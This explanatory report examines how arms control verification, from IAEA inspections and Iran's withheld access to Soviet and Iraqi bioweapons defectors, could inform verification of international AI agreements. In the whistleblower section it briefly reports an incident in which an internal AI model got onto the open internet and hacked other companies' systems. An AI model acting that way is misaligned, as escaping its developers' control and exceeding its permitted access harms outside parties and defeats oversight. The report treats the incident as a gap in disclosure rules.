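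Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* records that the United States did not reply and that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. During the treaty's last six years, no inspectors checked whether the two countries were keeping to its limits.

### Access to places the host has not declared

Both governments had listed the sites that inspectors visited at Votkinsk and at Russian missile bases. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, adopted after inspectors missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme, gives the agency's inspectors wider access. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear-related activities, including other buildings on nuclear sites and factories that make certain equipment. The agency can then ask to visit these places to check that the declaration is complete.

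The agency normally has to give 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another visit, they can ask to see any building there on two hours' notice. They may look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can remain long after the equipment is gone. The agency can also ask to take these samples at places the country has not declared.

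Inspectors still need a reason to look in a particular place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the IAEA combines its own information with tips from national intelligence agencies. The IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under the Additional Protocol than under older agreements, because doing so is politically easier. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest version of this system, but an undiscovered weapons programme would not appear in the record.

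The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspection rule on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. No state has asked for a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

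In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari attribute this partly to great-power politics, since few states want to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. An accuser may also have to reveal how it obtained its information, and it invites a challenge in return. The accused state can keep inspectors out of the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which may be long enough to remove the evidence. If the inspectors then find nothing, the accused state has an official result in its favour.

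For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. Governments would still have to agree on what counts as unusual. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a hidden training run might also send inspectors to many honest companies, and states would soon want a way to switch it off.

### What the IAEA has lost in Iran

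Iran's case shows how quickly inspectors' knowledge becomes outdated when they lose access. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had followed provisionally since 2016, and restricted the IAEA's monitoring. Later that year the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that it was losing "continuity of knowledge", according to the International Crisis Group. The phrase means an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are. If a camera stops recording for a month, restarting it doesn't fill the gap in that record.

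On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, in a campaign the United States later joined. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not hit, as Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA, 2025), but they had not got into the bombed ones. Iran never carried out the access agreement it had reached with the agency in Cairo, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

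On 22 June 2026 US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran would let inspectors return, calling this "a major milestone". The next day Iran's foreign ministry said it had no plans for them to visit the damaged sites (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). In August the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said inspectors could not enter these sites until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections (Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established*, 2026).

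As of November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the United States bombed. *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that Iran had also withheld the plant's design plans. In the previous three months, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

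The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, dated 13 June 2025, is 440.9 kilograms (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). At 60 per cent enrichment, this contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but it has not seen the stock for almost 18 months.

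If Iran let inspectors back in, they would first have to take a new baseline inventory of its nuclear material, partly by inspecting damaged tunnels. A gap in AI monitoring could be harder to repair. Inspectors can still weigh any uranium they find after a gap, but a training run finished during one would leave the chips unchanged, so examining them would not reveal it.

Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. In November, it told IAEA member states that there was no solid guarantee the United States would not use information from inspections to plan further strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. This fear is plausible whether or not Iran is also hiding uranium, because the United States sits on the board that receives the agency's findings and has been at war with Iran for nine months. However, a government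 that was hiding uranium could say the same thing.

### Why states refuse inspections that could help both sides

Coe and Vaynman think this problem has prevented many arms agreements. An arms race is expensive, so both sides should prefer a deal that gives the same balance of power for less money. They rarely make one, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can remove this fear by allowing inspections, but refuses because inspectors who can confirm that it is complying may also learn how to attack it.

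In their model, one state is tempted to arm and the other monitors it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first state will keep the agreement if:

R × [s + d × (1 − s)] ≥ s × G − k

Here R is the reward for keeping the agreement, s is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the monitor detects an unfinished effort. G is what the state would gain from the finished weapon compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The state loses the reward if the monitor catches it, and also if the effort succeeds, because the model assumes that everyone can see a finished weapon.

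Suppose the effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, the weapon is worth 100, trying costs 2 and the reward is 20. The monitor needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting the effort. If the weapon is worth 200 instead, the monitor needs about an 89 per cent chance. A government that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI would therefore need very close monitoring.

More access raises the chance of detecting cheating, but it also gives the monitor information that would help it in a war. Beyond a certain point, the monitor would gain more from using this information than from keeping the agreement. The agreement therefore needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the host. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, so the two sides reach no deal, although both would be better off with one.

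Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Saddam lived in the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting inspectors' requests would endanger the regime.

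Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between openness and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives, but this claim also depends on Washington having been willing to leave him in power if he disarmed, which is much less certain.

The INF negotiations are a better guide for people who want agreements. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have been able to study stealth technology and industrial processes. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one production plant, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing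 the details of permitted ones. Both sides knew this left some ways to cheat but judged the risk acceptable.

The model simplifies in two ways that matter for AI. It assumes there are no false alarms, but an honest AI company could easily produce suspicious readings. It also assumes that enough access makes detection certain. This is reasonable for a missile, which an inspector can recognise, but an inspector standing next to a rack of chips can't see what they are calculating.

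### Hiding the measurement from the inspector

Negotiators have tried to resolve the dilemma by limiting what inspectors learn once inside. Under managed access, the host may cover equipment, turn off screens, choose the route or let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. The Additional Protocol allows this to protect commercial secrets and information that could help someone build a bomb, but the host must still let the agency answer the question it came to investigate.

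Covers do not help when inspectors need to measure the secret object itself. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds weapons plutonium, but the detailed readings may reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier hides those readings by putting the detector and its computer in a sealed box that shows only a green or red light. The host then has to trust that the box will not leak the readings, and the inspector has to trust that the host has not rigged it to turn green.

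In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, published a test of a device that avoids electronics. It compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and produces tiny bubbles in a set of detectors. The pattern of bubbles would normally form a picture of the warhead, so the host secretly loads each detector with bubbles before the test. If the reference warhead would produce 300 bubbles in one detector and 600 in another, for example, the host loads 700 in the first and 400 in the second. A matching object brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape or material.

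The host could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake, so the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. The researchers tried the method on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes. Matching arrangements gave a flat result, and changing the cubes produced visible differences. The test of the physics succeeded, but it involved no real warhead and no inspectors under pressure from a hostile host. The method also shows only that two objects are the same, so somebody still has to establish that the reference is a genuine warhead.

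The closest equivalent for AI is to repeat parts of a training run on a neutral computer that reports only whether the results match the original. Daley wants the inspected party to be able to check what such a system collected, kept and passed on, rather than trust inspectors to ignore what they should not have seen. Recent work has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could do this against a hostile state.

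### A visit to a data centre

No treaty provides for inspections of data centres, but nuclear precedents suggest how such an inspection might work. Suppose two governments agree to declare every training run above a compute threshold, and inspectors want to visit a site with 100,000 declared chips.

Inspectors would first have to give notice. A day's warning is short enough for a chip count, because an operator would struggle to remove and replace thousands of servers unnoticed, especially if satellites or cameras were watching. But the operator could pause a forbidden training run, save it and start a permitted job within minutes, so even the Additional Protocol's two hours' notice would be far too long to catch the run in progress. A training run also leaves no equivalent of the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors can wipe off a wall. The notice itself reveals little, although a long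 list of requested sites might show the host what the other government suspects.

The inspectors would then check a random sample of chips against the declared list. This check would give good evidence of how much computing power the site has, but it would also reveal which suppliers the company uses, how quickly it is expanding and how much computing power the country could turn to military work. Baker thinks states could accept revealing some of this. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

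Inspectors would next check how the chips are connected. Training a large model requires chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while answering customers' questions mostly involves sending out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing any code.

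Limiting the data that each group of chips can send out could let the group write text but keep it from training a large model with other groups. As a rough estimate, a group that writes 100,000 words or parts of words a second sends out less than one megabyte a second. If it were helping other groups train a model with a trillion weights, it might have to share about two terabytes of adjustments each time the model is updated. At one megabyte a second, a single exchange would take 23 days. Developers can compress the data or exchange it less often, so the limit would have to be well below the rate that training normally needs. The limit would also rule out permitted training on those chips, and a group could still write text for another site to use in training. The layout of the network is a valuable commercial secret for the host, because it affects how efficiently a company can train its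 models.

Inspectors check for tampering by examining seals, cameras and the enclosures around chips, and by testing whether the chips run approved software. Without these checks, the other records are of little use. But the checks also show inspectors where the operator's machines may be weak, and the operator will worry that a visitor has left a listening device behind. Both sides would probably have to inspect every tool before it entered the building.

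The logs are the most direct evidence of whether a site is following the rule, because they list the jobs that the chips have run. Inspectors could check them against the power meters. Scher and Thiergart add that temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like from outside, which would make later checks based on power use more reliable. But a rival would want to see the code and the logs more than anything else in the building, because they could reveal new training methods, the timing of the next model and perhaps work for an intelligence agency.

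Interviews can fill in what the logs leave out. An engineer can explain why a job stopped halfway or say that a log is incomplete. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be useful for almost any kind of rule. But the engineer also knows the company's most valuable techniques, so a host would want a lawyer or an official in the room, which would make honest answers less likely.

### Can access make up for missing technology?

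Scher and Thiergart admit that many of the best technical tools for monitoring AI do not exist yet, but argue that physical access can often replace them. For instance, if chips can't securely report their location, inspectors can count them and install cameras. The *Summary* of their work by MIRI, the research institute where they were on the governance team, says governments could start doing this almost immediately.

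The experience at Votkinsk supports them, because inspectors worked there for more than a year and a half before the scanner was ready. If the two governments had waited for it, no inspectors would have been at the gate during that time.

The argument works well for locating chips, because inspectors need to see only the hardware, and states have accepted comparable visits to more sensitive places. It is also fairly convincing for the slow connections between groups of chips, which need only small changes to existing equipment. It is much weaker for checking what a particular job computed, because inspectors would need access to the code, the data or the model, which the host wants to protect. Repeating the job on a neutral computer would keep these hidden, but nobody has yet built one that both sides trust. More access can't replace that computer, because its purpose is to make access safe.

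They also assume that governments badly want an agreement. Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that even this may not be enough. Both superpowers wanted the INF Treaty, but they signed it only after narrowing the inspections and finding a sensor that protected their secrets.

A state could reduce the problem by moving its military and intelligence work into separate buildings and opening only the commercial ones to inspectors. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept at civilian sites with no role in national security. But a state that wanted to carry out a forbidden training run would do it in the closed buildings. The agreement would have to limit how many chips those buildings could hold, and inspectors would need some way to check that number from the outside or at the gate.

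Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it later, as happened with nuclear inspections. The IAEA began by inspecting research reactors before it covered whole countries, and the superpowers let inspectors see intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. For AI, that could mean starting with chip counts at a few commercial data centres. These visits would let both governments find out how much an inspector learns before they open anything more sensitive, though they would not show what the chips had computed.

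## Insiders, purchases and publications: how biological weapons programmes were found

A cleaned fermenter looks much the same whether it was used to produce anthrax or a vaccine, so biological inspectors face a similar difficulty to inspectors in a data centre. The Soviet Union and Iraq both ran large secret biological weapons programmes in the 1980s. Outsiders learned about them mainly from people who had worked in them and from records of their purchases.

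### Why biology is hard to monitor

Scientists can develop a biological weapons agent in a few rooms, and a production plant can pass for an ordinary pharmaceutical factory. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993), which assessed ways of checking for such programmes, rated a satellite's chance of detecting a violation as low, because microbiological work has few distinctive signs outside the building. It rated aircraft little better, except perhaps over an open-air test site.

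The equipment used to make biological weapons, such as fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers, is also used to make vaccines, animal feed and pesticides, and a factory can switch from one product to another.

Nuclear-style accounting fails for pathogens because they multiply. Given enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion descendants after a day. Inspectors who counted every vial in a laboratory would know little about the stock two days later, and a state that gave up all but one vial could rebuild its stock from it. Biology therefore has no counterpart to the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity.

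States may also study dangerous diseases to protect their own people. Researchers testing a vaccine or a gas mask may need to grow the pathogen and spray it into a sealed chamber, much as a weapons designer would. The Biological Weapons Convention allows this. It bans agents in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so whether a state is in violation depends on its intentions as well as on the agents it holds.

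Although frontier training still needs a large site, AI presents most of the same problems. For example, a model that a company trains to help defenders find software flaws could also help attackers.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

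In 1986 the members agreed to exchange annual declarations about high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks of disease and similar matters. The declarations are not legally binding, and members still disagree about whether they have to send them. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, no more than half the members sent declarations in any year before 2021, and the convention has no formal arrangement for compiling or summarising them. Participation has since improved to 113 declarations in 2024, from about 60 per cent of the members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report from the treaty's meetings in Geneva. The report adds that most people involved do not consider the declarations detailed enough to judge compliance.

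The experts of 1993 thought no state was likely to declare a forbidden activity, but they pointed out that leaving out a site others already knew about could raise suspicion. A declaration is therefore most useful to a government that has other evidence to compare it with.

The experts had met four times in Geneva in 1992 and 1993 and considered 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific journals and tracking exports. Others required access, such as interviewing staff, taking samples and stationing monitors at a plant. They concluded that no single measure could reliably separate permitted work from forbidden work. Some measures were more useful together than separately, although combining measures sometimes made their limitations worse.

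They also discussed two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine plant and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets.

In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations, visits and investigations to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The Arms Control Association records that the United States would not support the text "even with changes".

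The trial inspections give some reason to doubt the objection about business secrets, though two exercises among friendly governments are an easy test. The objection about verification is harder to dismiss, since the experts had found serious limits in every measure. The talks might have failed anyway, because some other governments were insisting on terms that would have weakened the convention. A conference to review the convention suspended its work on 7 December 2001 because of a dispute over the negotiating group's future (Rissanen, *Left in Limbo*, 2002).

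Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, while the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report.

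That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they may be. Delegates accept each paragraph provisionally, pending agreement on the whole text, so a failure at the end would undo the rest. On verification, they were still negotiating what a proposed new working group would discuss and whether any resulting arrangement could be binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes deep disagreement over transfer controls between states that want easier access to biological materials and equipment and states that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

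The group's last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027.

### What the Soviet defectors knew

The Soviet Union was among the first states to sign the convention. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines but secretly developed weapons from plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) treat this as a failure of the convention, which relied on self-reporting and did not detect the programme until defectors exposed it.

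Foreign governments did have one strong hint. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but they could not prove it, and some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The argument continued for more than a decade.

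In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He told British intelligence that Biopreparat's civilian work was largely a cover, and described efforts to make antibiotic-resistant plague. The programme was much larger than Western governments had thought. The British and American governments raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to let their experts see some of the sites.

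An American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The team saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs, which fitted Pasechnik's account. The hosts said the equipment was for defence and kept the visitors out of some areas. At one institute, a researcher told a British visitor that the laboratory was working with smallpox, but senior staff then denied it. The visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive, but they had no sample or document that would have forced the Soviet government to admit it.

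Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's first deputy director, joined a return visit to American sites that December. His superiors had told him that the United States had a secret programme too, but he saw only abandoned facilities. He moved to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He had been more senior than Pasechnik and gave a much fuller account. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that Moscow had continued the programme after joining the treaty and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

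In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to open non-military biological sites to visits, with military sites to follow. Teams visited sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994, but the governments never agreed on terms for visiting the military sites, and the visits stopped. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

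The defectors explained the purpose of the work and the chain of command behind it, which the visitors could not see for themselves. They also told the visitors which sites to ask to see. But defectors know only what happened before they left, so neither man could say what happened in the military institutes after 1992. Nobody with comparable knowledge has come forward in public since.

### Iraq's growth medium

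In Iraq, inspectors had gathered strong evidence before a senior official defected. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons and set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that it did. Iraq changed its account several times.

| Date | Iraq's account | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | It had no biological weapons or related facilities | The Security Council ordered it to declare them |
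| August 1991 | It had done military research, which it called defensive | UNSCOM's first biological inspection |
| July 1995 | It had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk, but filled no weapons | UNSCOM reported on its imports |
| August 1995 | It had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads | A senior official defected |

Iraq had imported growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections. UNSCOM obtained suppliers' records through other governments and found that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes in 1988, when its hospitals were using less than 200 kg a year. At that rate the purchase would have lasted nearly 200 years, although growth medium keeps for only a few years.

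Iraq said that its health ministry had ordered too much growth medium. The packaging made this hard to believe. Hospital laboratories buy medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils after opening, but much of Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kg. About 17 tonnes were also missing. Officials said that they had sent it to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had probably used the missing medium to grow biological agents.

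On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, a desert site it had previously described as an animal-feed factory, but it denied having filled any weapons with them. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials then accused him of hiding information from them, admitted that Iraq had filled bombs and warheads with the agents, and led inspectors to boxes of documents at his chicken farm.

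The inspectors compared Iraq's purchases of growth medium with an estimate of civilian need, much as a nuclear material balance compares two measurements. The estimate could be very rough because Iraq had bought nearly 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. The method depended on foreign companies' sales records, which would not have existed if Iraq had made its own medium. The UN inspectors also had powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

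The balance of growth medium could show that Iraq had secretly produced agent, but not what it had done with the agent. UNSCOM learned about the warheads only because Kamel defected, and it never accounted for all the medium.

### Insiders and whistleblower channels

Someone who works in an AI laboratory can supply the same kind of knowledge as Pasechnik did. An engineer might know things that satellite photographs would not show, for example that the company has found a training method that needs a tenth of the usual computing power, or that a manager switched off a safeguard to speed up an internal project.

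Developing frontier AI has so far required enough people to make leaks likely. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies publicly credit on well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of the 287 independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a serious violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. If only 20 people knew of the violation, the chance would be 18 per cent.

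A formal whistleblower programme is meant to make each insider more likely to report a violation. Baker and colleagues designed one for an international agreement in which the host government might try to silence its citizens. Ordinary encrypted messages would not be safe, because the employee's computer could be compromised or a camera could record the screen. The company would have to send relevant employees at intervals to a nearby building that the foreign verifier controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by the length of the conversation.

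During the visit, an employee could use a supervised computer to read the company's declarations about his or her own work. Neither the company's representative nor the verifier's would be able to see the screen. The employee could then tell the verifier whether the declarations were accurate. This would help when employees do not realise that they have seen a violation. For example, an engineer might consider a training run ordinary until he or she read the declarations and saw that the company had left it out.

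The company might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors against publication records and social media, and ask them questions that someone in their job should be able to answer. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree in advance on what employees may disclose, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier pressed for more.

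No government has agreed to anything like this. National laws offer less, and only to some employees. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, protects employees who reasonably believe their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. A federal bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. IFP supports such protections, partly because existing disclosure rules have large gaps. It says neither SB-53 nor a similar New York law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

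These laws are of limited use to a foreign government. They encourage employees to report to their own managers and authorities, so Australia, for instance, would hear about a danger at an American company only if the US government or the company passed the information on. An employee in China who reported directly to a foreign government could face prosecution for espionage.

### Purchases that do not fit the stated purpose

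The 1993 experts thought that trade and production data could help inspectors choose which sites to visit, though the data might quickly go out of date. For AI, the obvious purchases to track are chips, which a registry would record, but developers also need network switches, power equipment, cooling and sometimes rented computing. An order for unusually fast network equipment could suggest that a company plans to link its chips for training. A satellite image of the building would not show this.

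Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether a company's accounts add up and whether its spending makes sense for its business. A large AI company would invite questions if it claimed it had used a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. They also point out that avoiding one kind of monitoring can leave traces that another kind can detect. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under water, but few companies have built one there, and their staff and invoices could provide further evidence.

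The Iraqi calculation would be hard to repeat with chips, however. Iraq's hospitals needed very little growth medium, whereas AI companies have a legitimate commercial use for almost any number of chips. A company that bought twice as many chips as its declared business required could say it expected demand to grow, and it might be right. Financial records would be stronger evidence against a weather institute or a small university that had bought 20,000 chips.

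Purchases with a narrower use could be more revealing. If a developer hired dozens of virologists to write training exercises, for example, a monitor would have good reason to ask what the model was for. The company might answer that it was testing whether its safeguards could stop dangerous requests. As with defensive biological research, purchase records alone would not show whether this was true.

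### Hiring, publications and sudden silence

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on nuclear fission. He found that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working secretly on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. He could infer this from open journals because he knew how much these physicists had published before.

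His method works only in a field where people normally publish, as they once did in AI. IFP notes that OpenAI published detailed information about the design, data and training of GPT-3 in 2020, and that Google published a detailed study in 2022 of how a model's capabilities depend on computing power, data and design. Companies now disclose very little of this kind. A monitor learns almost nothing when a laboratory that already keeps its methods secret does not publish a new one.

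Silence would be more informative from a company such as DeepSeek, which has published detailed accounts of its models. If it stopped publishing, or if the specialists in one subject all stopped at about the same time, a monitor would have reason to look more closely. Even then, the company might only be protecting a commercial advantage.

Job advertisements and staff profiles can show what a laboratory plans to do before it has anything to publish. A company that starts recruiting chip designers or specialists in military contracts reveals part of its strategy. Staff numbers are becoming harder to interpret, though. IFP wants companies to disclose how their employment of human researchers is changing relative to their use of AI for research. Without such figures, an outsider could mistake a laboratory that had automated much of its work for one that was cutting back.

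Open sources are also easy to collect. Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate nuclear programmes and assessed whether each could have an AI equivalent, based on technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, the willingness of those involved and the time required. Of the three tools described in detail, the study rated an open-source database the most feasible, followed by voluntary reporting and then compulsory hardware inventories.

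Twice a day, the IAEA's database collects news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts, using keywords related to nuclear technology. Software labels each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and estimates its relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items for their assigned countries. Analysts use the results in annual reviews of each state's nuclear programme, alongside the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings.

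An AI version could cover model releases, research papers, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Krawec considers it one of the strongest candidates for early action because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. That rating reflects how easy the database would be to set up, not how much it would reveal. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete, and the 1993 experts likewise thought that monitoring biological publications would give only a partial picture. The database might be most useful as a record of what each laboratory normally publishes, since a monitor needs such a record to notice when publication stops.

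Voluntary reporting would build on the "system cards" in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec suggests adding known cases of misuse, outside audits and detailed results from attempts to break the safeguards. Companies might agree in order to avoid stricter laws. The declarations under the biological weapons convention are a discouraging precedent. After nearly four decades, about 40 per cent of members still submit none, and the forms reveal little about the states of most concern.

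### Intercepted communications

Intelligence agencies can also collect information by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computer systems. These methods could reveal that managers had discussed releasing a model that failed a safety test, or that a government had ordered a project to be kept secret. They can show what people intend, as a defector's account can, but may do so while there is still time to act.

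IFP recommends that American agencies devote more effort to monitoring Chinese AI, including laboratory executives, leading researchers, regulators and chip companies. It wants specialists from different agencies to work in one organisation with access to the same raw intelligence, and outside AI experts to help them interpret it. The aim would be to warn senior officials when a Chinese project posed an imminent danger, and to detect smuggled chips and broken safety commitments. Outside experts would help because an analyst who does not understand a training method can make little use of an intercepted remark about it.

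Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their verification methods because it can work without the other side's consent. They say the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They would still leave spying to states, since allowing an international body to spy would expose its members to new risks. A country with weak intelligence services could rely on other countries' stronger ones. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, for example, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other.

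That arrangement would work only if Washington and Beijing chose to share what they found. Each might keep quiet to protect a source or avoid a quarrel, as London and Washington did when they took Pasechnik's information to Gorbachev privately. A third country would also have little protection against a secret understanding between the two.

### False reports and closed systems

People who offer secrets have their own motives, and some lie. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented mobile germ laboratories, and his story contributed to the American misjudgement of Iraq in 2002–03. Others know a great deal but exaggerate. Specialists accept the main part of Alibek's account, for instance, but have disputed some of his later claims about genetically engineered viruses.

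A source with a strong motive can still be right, however. Wasil and colleagues recall that an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. The group wanted to replace the Iranian government, so there was good reason to treat its claims with caution. IAEA inspectors then went to Iran and found that it had broken its obligations. They could check the claims because the group's information led to physical sites.

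Claims about AI will often be harder to check. If a defector describes a secret data centre, a government can look for it. If he describes a training method, the evidence may be a few pages of code that only the company has, or that he could have written himself. Another laboratory could test whether the method works, but not whether the company used it.

Paying whistleblowers may encourage both honest and false reports. The SEC, the American financial regulator, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helps it collect, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Baker and colleagues would consider similar rewards for reports about AI, but would pay only after investigators had independently confirmed the allegation. They also suggest offering asylum, because a whistleblower in a hostile country might lose far more than a job.

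The Soviet case suggests that insiders in a closed system may very rarely reveal what they know. Alibek put Biopreparat's staff at about 30,000, and the organisation had existed for some 15 years when Pasechnik defected. That is one decisive disclosure in roughly 450,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project with 287 people would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing one in a year. The comparison is crude, since many of Biopreparat's employees did not know what their work was for and few could travel abroad. But a government determined to hide an AI project could impose similar conditions by choosing a small and loyal team, telling most of them only what they needed to know and preventing them from travelling abroad.

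Automation may make such a team easier to assemble. As AI systems do more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report a violation, although companies will probably still need managers and data-centre staff. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could leave out this training or remove it later, but the people who did so could report it.

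## Judging purpose from behaviour: satellites in orbit and foreign AI models

A closed programme may never produce a defector, and a suspicious purchase often has an innocent explanation, but a monitor can still watch what the finished product does. Governments have relied on this to monitor foreign satellites since the 1960s, because they have no practical way to board them and see what they carry.

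### What space law lets states check

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The ban does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, or a missile that carries a nuclear warhead through space to a target. A state may also build a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, as long as it keeps the weapon on the ground.

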